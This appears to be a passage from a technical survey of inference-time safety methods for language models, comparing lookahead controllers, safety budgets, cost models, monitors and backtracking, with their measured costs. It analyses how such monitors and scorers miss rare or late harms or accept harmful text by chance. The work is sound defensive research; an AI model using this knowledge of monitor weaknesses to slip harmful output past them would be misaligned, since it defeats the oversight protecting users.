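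How much a longer lookahead helped depended on the task. On HumanEval, accuracy rose from 45.1% with one step of lookahead to 57.3% with six. On GSM8K, where one step already gave 77.0%, five more added only 1.5 points. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at once, did as well as Predictive-Decoding on both mathematics tests.

Ma and colleagues didn't test safety, and the version in the table wouldn't suit it. A base model that tends to answer a request harmfully gives harmful rollouts a high probability, so this J would favour them. A safety method would need an external score. Ma and colleagues did test an external score on GSM8K, using a reward model trained to judge mathematical reasoning, and accuracy reached 89.9%. Ranking complete solutions with the same reward model gave 85.9%.

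### A safety budget in InferenceGuard

InferenceGuard, by contrast, is a safety method that gives each answer a budget for harm (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*). A cost model assigns a cost to the partial text at each token, and the controller includes the remaining budget in the state. If the budget is 10 and the costs are 3, 0, 4 and 5, the remaining budget is 7, 7, 3 and then −2. The full formula also includes a discount factor close to one.

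InferenceGuard's rule applies to every answer separately, whereas a limit on average harm would allow some very harmful answers if the others were harmless enough. While the budget is positive, the controller minimises the task cost, which measures how unhelpful the answer is. Once the budget runs out, the task cost becomes infinite in the theory and a large number n in practice.

The theorem states that the best policy for this problem is "almost surely" safe, which means safe with probability one. An answer that exceeds the budget has infinite cost, so any policy with a positive probability of producing one has infinite expected cost. Therefore, if the best policy has a finite expected cost, its probability of exceeding the budget must be zero.

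The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that some policy has a finite expected cost, which means that the system can avoid dead ends from the start. The controller must also find the best policy, which no search over a limited number of samples can ensure. The cost model has to recognise harm, and its costs must never be negative, because otherwise harmless text could restore part of the budget. Yet the researchers report average costs between −0.5 and −1.05 for one group of experiments. Unless they set negative costs to zero during the search, their cost model doesn't satisfy this last assumption.

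An earlier version of *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* concluded that InferenceGuard "ensures" safe responses almost surely. The June 2025 version says InferenceGuard "aims to ensure" this with respect to the given cost model, which describes the result better.

In practice, InferenceGuard samples 128 blocks of 32 tokens, keeps the best 32 blocks and extends those, up to a total of 128 tokens. The unfinished texts can be scored by a critic, a network that uses the base model's internal state to predict whether any budget will be left at the end and how helpful the answer will be. A text gets the penalty n if the critic puts its probability of staying within budget at 0.5 or less. The critic is trained on answers that the base model wrote without intervention, so it is another outcome-based value function with a threshold.

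If all the blocks fail, the program samples again and, at each position, strongly penalises the tokens that the failed blocks had there. The main experiments allow at most two rounds of sampling. If the second round also fails, the program continues with those blocks anyway, so unlike a predictive safety filter, it has no safe fallback.

The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed within budget. The beam search in the third column uses the same budget but doesn't sample again after a failure:

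| Base model and prompts | Base model | Beam search with budget | InferenceGuard | InferenceGuard with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 29.5 | 58.9 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Beaver-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 75.9 | 97.4 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Vicuna-7B, HEx-PHI | 48.0 | 89.3 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 95.0 | 98.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 53.2 | 81.4 | 90.9 | – |
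| Llama-3.1-8B, HH-RLHF | 23.5 | 83.2 | 98.5 | – |

On Alpaca, which has had no safety training, sampling again after a failure seems to account for most of the advantage over beam search. The critic added another six points on Alpaca but made almost no difference on the other models. InferenceGuard also kept answers helpful. With the critic, its average helpfulness reward was 6.50, compared with 6.15 for the base model. ARGS, a token-by-token method, kept 81.6% of Alpaca's answers within budget when it used the cost model, but their average helpfulness reward was only 0.19.

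The percentages depend heavily on the cost model, which both guided the search and scored the answers. On HH-RLHF, 95% of Vicuna's unfiltered answers counted as safe, compared with 23.5% of the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B's. The researchers used a different cost model for Llama, which probably explains much of this gap.

They also used a version of DeepSeek-R1 as an independent judge to compare each method's answers with Alpaca's. InferenceGuard with the critic won 76.8% of the comparisons on harmlessness. Beam search with the same budget won 75%, although it had 256 samples in this test. These results confirm that InferenceGuard makes Alpaca less harmful, but show little difference between the two methods. The larger gap between them in the table may partly reflect how well each search satisfies one particular cost model. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around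 a model's safety training, to future work.

### Calculating the future with a simpler model

Sampling covers only a few of the possible continuations. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), which replaces the base model with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model for which a program can sum over all continuations. At each token, a hidden Markov model is in one of a fixed number of states, and that state determines the probabilities of the token and of the next state.

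Consider a model with two states, calm and hostile. From calm, it moves to hostile with probability 0.1, and from hostile it moves to calm with probability 0.2. It never produces an insult in the calm state, but 30% of the tokens in the hostile state are insults. Let a_n and b_n be the probabilities that the next n tokens contain no insult, starting from calm and hostile. Then

a_n = 0.9 a_{n−1} + 0.1 × 0.7 × b_{n−1}

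b_n = 0.2 a_{n−1} + 0.8 × 0.7 × b_{n−1}

with a_0 = b_0 = 1. After three rounds, a_3 is 0.88 and b_3 is 0.53. These figures take every possible three-token continuation into account, and each further token requires only one more round. The results also don't depend on the prefix, so a program can calculate them once and store them.

The prefix affects the chance of no insult only through the probability of each current state. If the current state is calm with probability 0.6, that chance is 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.53, or about 0.74. An ordinary hidden Markov model estimates the current state badly. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues changed "they fired the coach after just one" to "they fired the employee after just one", the model's next-word predictions hardly changed. LTLA instead estimates the current state from the base model's hidden state, and correctly gives "season" and "game" a higher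 probability after "coach".

The calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model, but not for the base model. The hidden Markov model carries information forward from the prefix only through its current state. The researchers prove that the amount of this information is at most the logarithm of the number of states. With 1,024 states, the limit is ten bits, or the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about everything written so far.

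LTLA can still guarantee that a text follows simple rules about words, because it can rule out any token after which the text could no longer satisfy the rule. In one test, the text had to contain certain keywords, and a small program tracked which were still missing. All of LTLA's texts contained every keyword, compared with 47% of FUDGE's. The finished texts that contain every keyword form a terminal set, and the program can check without error whether a text belongs to it.

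Toxicity has no such definition, so the researchers used a classifier that adds up a separate contribution for each token. This keeps the calculation manageable but ignores how words combine, so "kill" contributes the same amount in "kill time" as in a threat.

On RealToxicityPrompts, LTLA reduced the average toxicity of GPT-2 Large's continuations from 0.254 to 0.015. An ordinary hidden Markov model reached 0.016, so LTLA's better estimate of the current state barely affected toxicity. It improved quality more in the keyword test, where LTLA's texts were closer to human-written ones. The toxicity result supports looking ahead, but GPT-2 is an old model, and toxic words are the kind of harm this classifier recognises most easily.

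### Planning across layers

Planning ahead can also mean planning across the layers that compute a single token. The barrier methods of Silvestre and colleagues and Singh and colleagues, described earlier, treat these layers as time steps. A predictive controller could do the same, planning small changes to the hidden state at every layer so that the state at the last layer has an acceptable score.

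Spreading the correction across layers can make it much smaller. Suppose the score at the last layer has to rise by 1. A change u_1 at an early layer quadruples by the last layer, a change u_2 at a middle layer doubles, and a change u_3 at the last layer stays the same size. The changes must therefore satisfy 4u_1 + 2u_2 + u_3 = 1. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is u_1 = 4/21, u_2 = 2/21 and u_3 = 1/21, which gives a sum of about 0.05. Acting only at the last layer would require u_3 = 1, which gives a sum of 1.

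But a plan across all the layers of a network still ends with the next token. In the token tree, it would efficiently steer the model towards A if the last layer were scored with the ordinary classifier. To avoid the dead end, that score would have to predict how the text will end. Layers and future tokens are therefore separate horizons, and extending one doesn't extend the other.

### What trial continuations miss

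Rollouts help only if they reach the harm, and a 32-token block can't reveal harm that comes hundreds of tokens later. But longer blocks can lower the reward. When Ji and colleagues lengthened InferenceGuard's blocks from 16 to 64 tokens on Alpaca, keeping 32 of 128 samples each time, the share of answers within budget rose from 94.3% to 96.8%, but the average reward fell from 7.14 to 5.71, perhaps because the search had fewer chances to choose a more helpful continuation.

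Even a long enough rollout can miss a rare harm. If 5% of the continuations from a prefix are harmful, five independent rollouts will all miss the harm 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 rollouts, or 299 if only 1% of continuations are harmful. Comparing two options is even harder. If one has a 5% risk and the other 1%, five rollouts from each will show no harm 74% of the time, which gives the controller no basis for choosing the safer one.

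Replanning reduces this problem if the text can still recover. If the text later enters a branch where half of the continuations are harmful, five new rollouts would all be harmless only about 3% of the time, so the controller would usually detect the harm while it could still change course. A method that has already committed to a long block has fewer chances to do so.

A controller that keeps a whole rollout outputs exactly the text it checked. Predictive-Decoding keeps only the first step of a rollout and discards the rest, so the final text may contain a rare harm that appeared in none of the rollouts. A controller can replan and still have checked text to fall back on if it stores the last complete rollout that passed, as a predictive safety filter does with its backup plan.

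Safe continuations can be rare too. If only 2% of continuations are safe, five rollouts have less than a 10% chance of including a safe one, while 128 have a 92% chance. Searching widely therefore makes sense when the base model is likely to cause harm, and the results on Alpaca show how much it can help.

But testing more candidates also gives the scorer more chances to accept a harmful text by mistake. If all the candidates are harmful and the scorer wrongly accepts 5% of harmful texts, with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 23% with five candidates and 99.9% with 128. In that case, sampling again until something passes, as the multi-step version of CBF-LLM does, makes it almost certain that a harmful text will be accepted. Extending each rollout to a complete text reduces these errors only if the scorer is more accurate on complete texts than on fragments.

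## What looking ahead costs, and how to do it only when needed

Every candidate that a controller generates or scores takes computing time, and the user usually has to wait for it. The methods use this time differently, so the easiest way to compare them is to count how much work each one does per token of the finished answer.

### Counting the work per token

For each token, a token filter such as CBF-LLM runs the base model once, then scores candidate texts until it has found 30 admissible tokens. Each candidate takes one scorer call, whether the filter accepts or rejects it. In the 2025 experiment by Miyaoka and Inoue, this comes to about 40 calls per token with γ = 0.2 and about 380 with γ = 1.

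A value function on the hidden state needs only one call to a small network, because the base model has already computed the hidden state. BRT-Align's network for Qwen2-1.5B has about 26 million parameters, less than 2% of the base model's 1.5 billion, and the arithmetic for one call is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A longer horizon doesn't add computation to the call, so a network that predicts an insult 40 tokens ahead takes no longer to run than one of the same size that checks the current text for insults.

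Rollouts take much more computation. K rollouts of H tokens contain KH tokens in total, so a controller that keeps n tokens generates KH/n tokens for each token in the answer. With K = 5 and H = 3, that is five if the controller keeps a whole block, and 15 if it keeps only the first token and plans again. InferenceGuard samples 128 blocks of 32 tokens at a time, so it generates 128 tokens for each one in the answer, or 256 if it samples a second round.

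Waiting time can grow more slowly than the work because a GPU can extend several rollouts at once. But the model has to generate the tokens within a rollout one after another, so each token in the answer takes at least H/n model steps, however many rollouts run in parallel. In the example with H = 3, that means one step per token if the controller keeps the whole block and three if it keeps only one token. On a busy server, parallel rollouts also use capacity that could serve other users.

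Rollouts multiply the base model's computation, so a 15-fold increase remains 15-fold for a larger model. The small network adds proportionally less as the base model grows, and BRT-Align's design would add only about 1% to the parameters of Llama-2-7B.

### Measured times

The table below lists times measured in five papers. Rows are comparable only if they share a paper and a base model, because hardware, prompts and answer lengths differed between papers. The last row comes from *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which reports times for GeDi, an earlier method that uses trained classifiers to adjust the probabilities at every token.

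| Study | Method | Base model | Timed unit | Without the method | With the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miyaoka and Inoue | CBF-LLM, single tokens, γ from 0 to 0.8 | Llama 3 8B | one token | 0.114 s | 0.135–0.141 s |
| | CBF-LLM, single tokens, γ = 1 | Llama 3 8B | one token | 0.114 s | 0.548 s |
| | CBF-LLM, three-token blocks, K = 2 / K = 5 | Llama 3 8B | one token | – | 0.157 s / 0.419 s |
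| | Best-of-K, three-token blocks, K = 2 / K = 5 | Llama 3 8B | one token | – | 0.309 s / 1.05 s |
| Tran and colleagues | BarrierSteer | Qwen2-1.5B | whole test run | 35.3 s | 39.4 s |
| | SaP | Qwen2-1.5B | whole test run | 35.3 s | 102.1 s |
| Karnik and Bansal | BRT-Align, recursive | Llama-2-7B / gpt-oss-20b | one answer | – | 0.91 s / 2.40 s |
| | SaP | Llama-2-7B / gpt-oss-20b | one answer | – | 1.75 s / 2.67 s |
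| | RE-Control | Llama-2-7B / gpt-oss-20b | one answer | – | 5.76 s / 11.73 s |
| Yidou-Weng and colleagues | LTLA | GPT-2 Large | decoding time | – | 14% longer |
| Dong and colleagues | GeDi | GPT-2 Medium | 50 tokens | 0.12 s | 0.98 s |

CBF-LLM's single-token filter made generation about 18% to 24% slower for every γ below 1. The added time is only about half a millisecond per scorer call, so the program probably scores many candidates at once.

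With three-token blocks, best-of-K took about twice as long as CBF-LLM, and Miyaoka and Inoue count generation time among CBF-LLM's advantages. But as published, CBF-LLM should be at least as slow as best-of-K, because best-of-K stops after K blocks, while CBF-LLM generates at least K blocks and continues if any of them fail. The difference probably comes from how the researchers implemented the two methods.

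Tran and colleagues also timed the correction alone, on tokens that needed it. BarrierSteer took 2.4 ms per corrected token and SaP took 191 ms. They attribute the difference to SaP's search, which runs 100 steps of gradient descent. But SaP still took 140 ms with a single step, so the other 99 steps add only 51 ms, and most of the time must go to something else.

Comparing two versions of BarrierSteer is more informative, since both use the same barriers. The version that solves the full quadratic program took 34 ms, and the version that merges the barriers first took 2.4 ms. The gap widens with the number of barriers, which matters for a system with a separate barrier for each type of harm. With 60 barriers, the quadratic program took 275 ms and the merged version 8.8 ms.

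Over a whole test run, BarrierSteer added 12% to the generation time and SaP added 189%. The gap is much smaller than for single corrections, because the base model also takes time and some tokens need no correction.

### Can a forecast be cheaper than a one-step correction?

BarrierSteer shows that a one-step correction can be fast, but BRT-Align is a better test of whether looking ahead can be fast. BRT-Align was faster than SaP on all five models that Karnik and Bansal tested. SaP took 1.7 to 2.1 times as long on the four smaller models, but only 1.1 times as long on gpt-oss-20b. So a method with a learned forecast can take less time at inference than a one-step method that solves an optimisation problem.

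The times also depend on how often each method intervenes. SaP flagged almost every text from Llama-2-7B as unsafe, so it probably ran its slow correction on many texts that didn't need it. BRT-Align flagged about a quarter of the safe texts.

The smaller advantage on gpt-oss-20b is harder to explain. A slower base model would reduce the ratio between the two times, but the absolute difference was also smaller, at 0.3 seconds compared with 0.8 to 1.1 seconds on the other models. Karnik and Bansal don't report times for unsteered generation, which would show how much time each method adds.

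A learned forecast takes little computation, but acting on it can take a lot. RE-Control also uses one, and it was the slowest method on every model. It runs 80 to 200 gradient updates at each token, depending on the model, and it took longest on the two models for which the researchers chose 200. BRT-Align instead tries random vectors, and only when the forecast is bad.

LTLA keeps its overhead low by avoiding two large calculations. The first is running the base model on every possible next token, which would take about 50,000 evaluations per step for GPT-2. LTLA instead updates its hidden Markov model for all of these tokens in one batch. The second is predicting a new hidden Markov model for every prefix, which would mean recalculating the future probabilities at each step. Because LTLA uses one model for all prefixes and stores the results, a 100-token answer takes 100 rounds of calculation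 rather than about 5,000.

### What the forecasts cost to train

A learned forecast takes little compute to use because developers do most of the computation beforehand, when they prepare the data and train the network. Karnik and Bansal drew their training prompts from BeaverTails, whose training set has about 301,000 prompts. If they used every prompt and the continuations averaged 50 tokens, preparing the data would take about 15 million generated tokens and as many classifier calls. Training the network for the recursive version then took 40 to 50 passes through the data, including those used to train the simpler version it starts from.

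CBF-LLM needs no such preparation if a suitable classifier already exists. But at 40 calls per token, filtering only about 12,500 texts of 30 tokens would take 15 million classifier calls. A popular chatbot would produce that many texts quickly, so training a forecast would soon save computation overall. For a small experiment, the filter would need less computation.

BarrierSteer takes much less compute to train. On two NVIDIA H200 GPUs, extracting the hidden states took 15 to 25 minutes for Qwen2-1.5B and 45 to 60 minutes for Gemma-2-9B, and training the barriers took another two to ten minutes. Circuit Breaker, a defence that trains an add-on to the model itself, took less than an hour per model, so BarrierSteer doesn't save much time over changing the model in this case.

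Developers also have to repeat some of this work when the base model or the rules change. BRT-Align and BarrierSteer need a new network for each base model, because different models represent the same text with different hidden states. They also need new labels and more training for each new definition of harm. LTLA's hidden Markov model has to match the base model too, but the same one can be used for many different rules. A new list of required keywords only requires calculating a new table of future probabilities.

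### Planning only after an alarm

A controller can save most of the cost of rollouts by generating them only when a cheaper check raises an alarm. Suppose it plans for a share f of the tokens and generates c tokens for each of these. The average number of generated tokens per token in the answer is then

1 + f(c − 1).

With c = 15, planning at every token requires generating 15 tokens per output token. Planning at only 5% of tokens reduces the average to 1.7, plus the computation for the check.

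False alarms reduce the saving. If BRT-Align's recursive monitor had the same error rates on BeaverTails as in its detection test, it would flag about 35% of Llama-2-7B's answers, although only 14% are offensive. Planning throughout each flagged answer would then mean generating an average of 5.9 tokens per token of output. The average would be 4.8 with the final-label version, which would flag 27% of answers, and 3.0 with a perfect monitor. Planning only from the alarm onward would reduce all three averages.

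False alarms do less damage when an alarm triggers rollouts than when it stops the answer. If the rollouts show that the base model's own continuation is fine, the controller can keep it, and the user only waits a little longer. Missed alarms are worse, because the planner never runs. If the monitor catches 60% of harmful answers, the system can prevent at most 60%, even with a perfect planner. So it makes sense to set a sensitive threshold and use the rollouts to filter out false alarms, as long as the extra computing time is acceptable.

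The alarm also has to come early enough, so a value network is a better trigger than a check on the current score. In the driving simulation, even a good fallback controller barely helped when a one-step monitor triggered it.

### Checking less often

Another way to save time is to skip some of the checks. Suppose one check costs as much as generating c tokens, and each new token has a small probability q of making the text unacceptable. If the controller checks every n tokens and discards the last n after a failure, the extra cost per token is approximately

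c/n + qn.

The first term is the computation spent on checking, and the second is the computation spent on rewriting. Their sum is smallest at n = √(c/q). With c = 1 and q = 0.01, the best interval is ten tokens, which adds computation equivalent to generating 0.2 tokens for each token of text. Checking after every token would add 1.01. If q rises to 0.04, the best interval falls to five tokens, so the controller should check more often when the text is riskier.

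Dong and colleagues' LLMSafeGuard varies the interval in this way. It compares the candidate texts from beam search with examples of text to avoid, such as toxic comments. Sentence-BERT, a small language model, turns each text into a vector, and LLMSafeGuard rejects a candidate if its cosine similarity to any example is 0.3 or more. It checks more often when the candidates are more similar to the examples.

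LLMSafeGuard doesn't need a specially trained classifier, so an operator can add a new rule by supplying examples. But the number of comparisons grows with the number of examples, so the researchers group similar examples and keep only some from each group.

Checking only at selected steps reduced inference time by at least 24% compared with checking at every step, and the text was about equally safe. The possible saving depends on how much of the running time the checks take. BarrierSteer's checks and corrections take about 11% of its running time, so skipping some of them could save at most that much.

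Dong and colleagues also hoped that intervening less would preserve fluency. They measured fluency with perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. GPT-2's ordinary output had a perplexity of 5.6, compared with 29.0 under GeDi and 69.3 under CriticControl, both of which intervene at every token. These methods also differ from LLMSafeGuard in how they change the probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from how often they intervene.

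Similarity to known examples is measured on the text so far, so it may not reveal a sudden change. The answer that condemns poaching and then offers a guide to it would look harmless until the word "However". If the next check is 20 tokens away, the model may already have written part of the guide by then. Skipping checks is therefore much safer if the controller can take tokens back.

### Taking tokens back

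If all the candidates fail a check, LLMSafeGuard can return to the previous check and continue from there. This method, called rollback or backtracking, adds little computation when failures are rare, because the controller generates an alternative only after an attempt fails. Suppose each complete answer has a 10% chance of failing, and the controller starts again until one passes. It generates an average of 1.1 answers, compared with five for best-of-five. If 98% of the answers fail, the average rises to 50.

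The controller may need to go back further than the previous check. In the token tree, every route that begins with A fails at the third token, so the controller has to return to the first token and choose B. If it tries 30 candidates at each position and always steps back by one token, it may test 900 texts that begin with A before it returns to the first token. A value function could help by showing where the predicted outcome became worse.

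After a rollback, the controller also has to avoid generating the same failed text again. Beam search is deterministic, so it will repeat that text from the same prefix unless something changes. LLMSafeGuard keeps a list of rejected candidates, but its pseudocode clears the list at the start of each step, so the rollback function would have to exclude the failed text in some other way.

Developers can also train the model to backtrack, for example by producing a special token that makes the program discard the answer so far and start again. This removes the need for a separate check during generation, but the model then has to detect its own mistakes.

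### When it is too late to take something back

Deleting tokens removes them from the prefix, so they no longer influence what the model writes next, but people who have already read them may still remember them or have a screenshot.

A system can keep the option to backtrack by holding back the most recent tokens. At the unfiltered speed in Miyaoka and Inoue's experiment, a buffer of 30 tokens would delay the first words by about 3.4 seconds. The text would then appear at normal speed, since the system could release one old token for each new one. But the buffer has to be at least as long as the delay in detecting harm. Li and colleagues' streaming monitor read about 75 words of a harmful answer on average before stopping it. If that is 100 tokens, a buffer that covers the average case would delay the first words by more than 11 seconds at the same speed.

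Actions are harder to reverse than text. If an agent has sent an email or paid a bill, deleting the tokens that triggered the action doesn't undo it. The agent may even pay the bill again, because the prefix no longer records the payment. In the shopping experiment, the agent could remove only five items, and deleting the text of a removal wouldn't have given it another attempt.

A guardrail for an agent has to check each action before the program carries it out. It can let the agent rewrite a draft email many times at little risk, but it should run its most thorough check before the agent sends the email.
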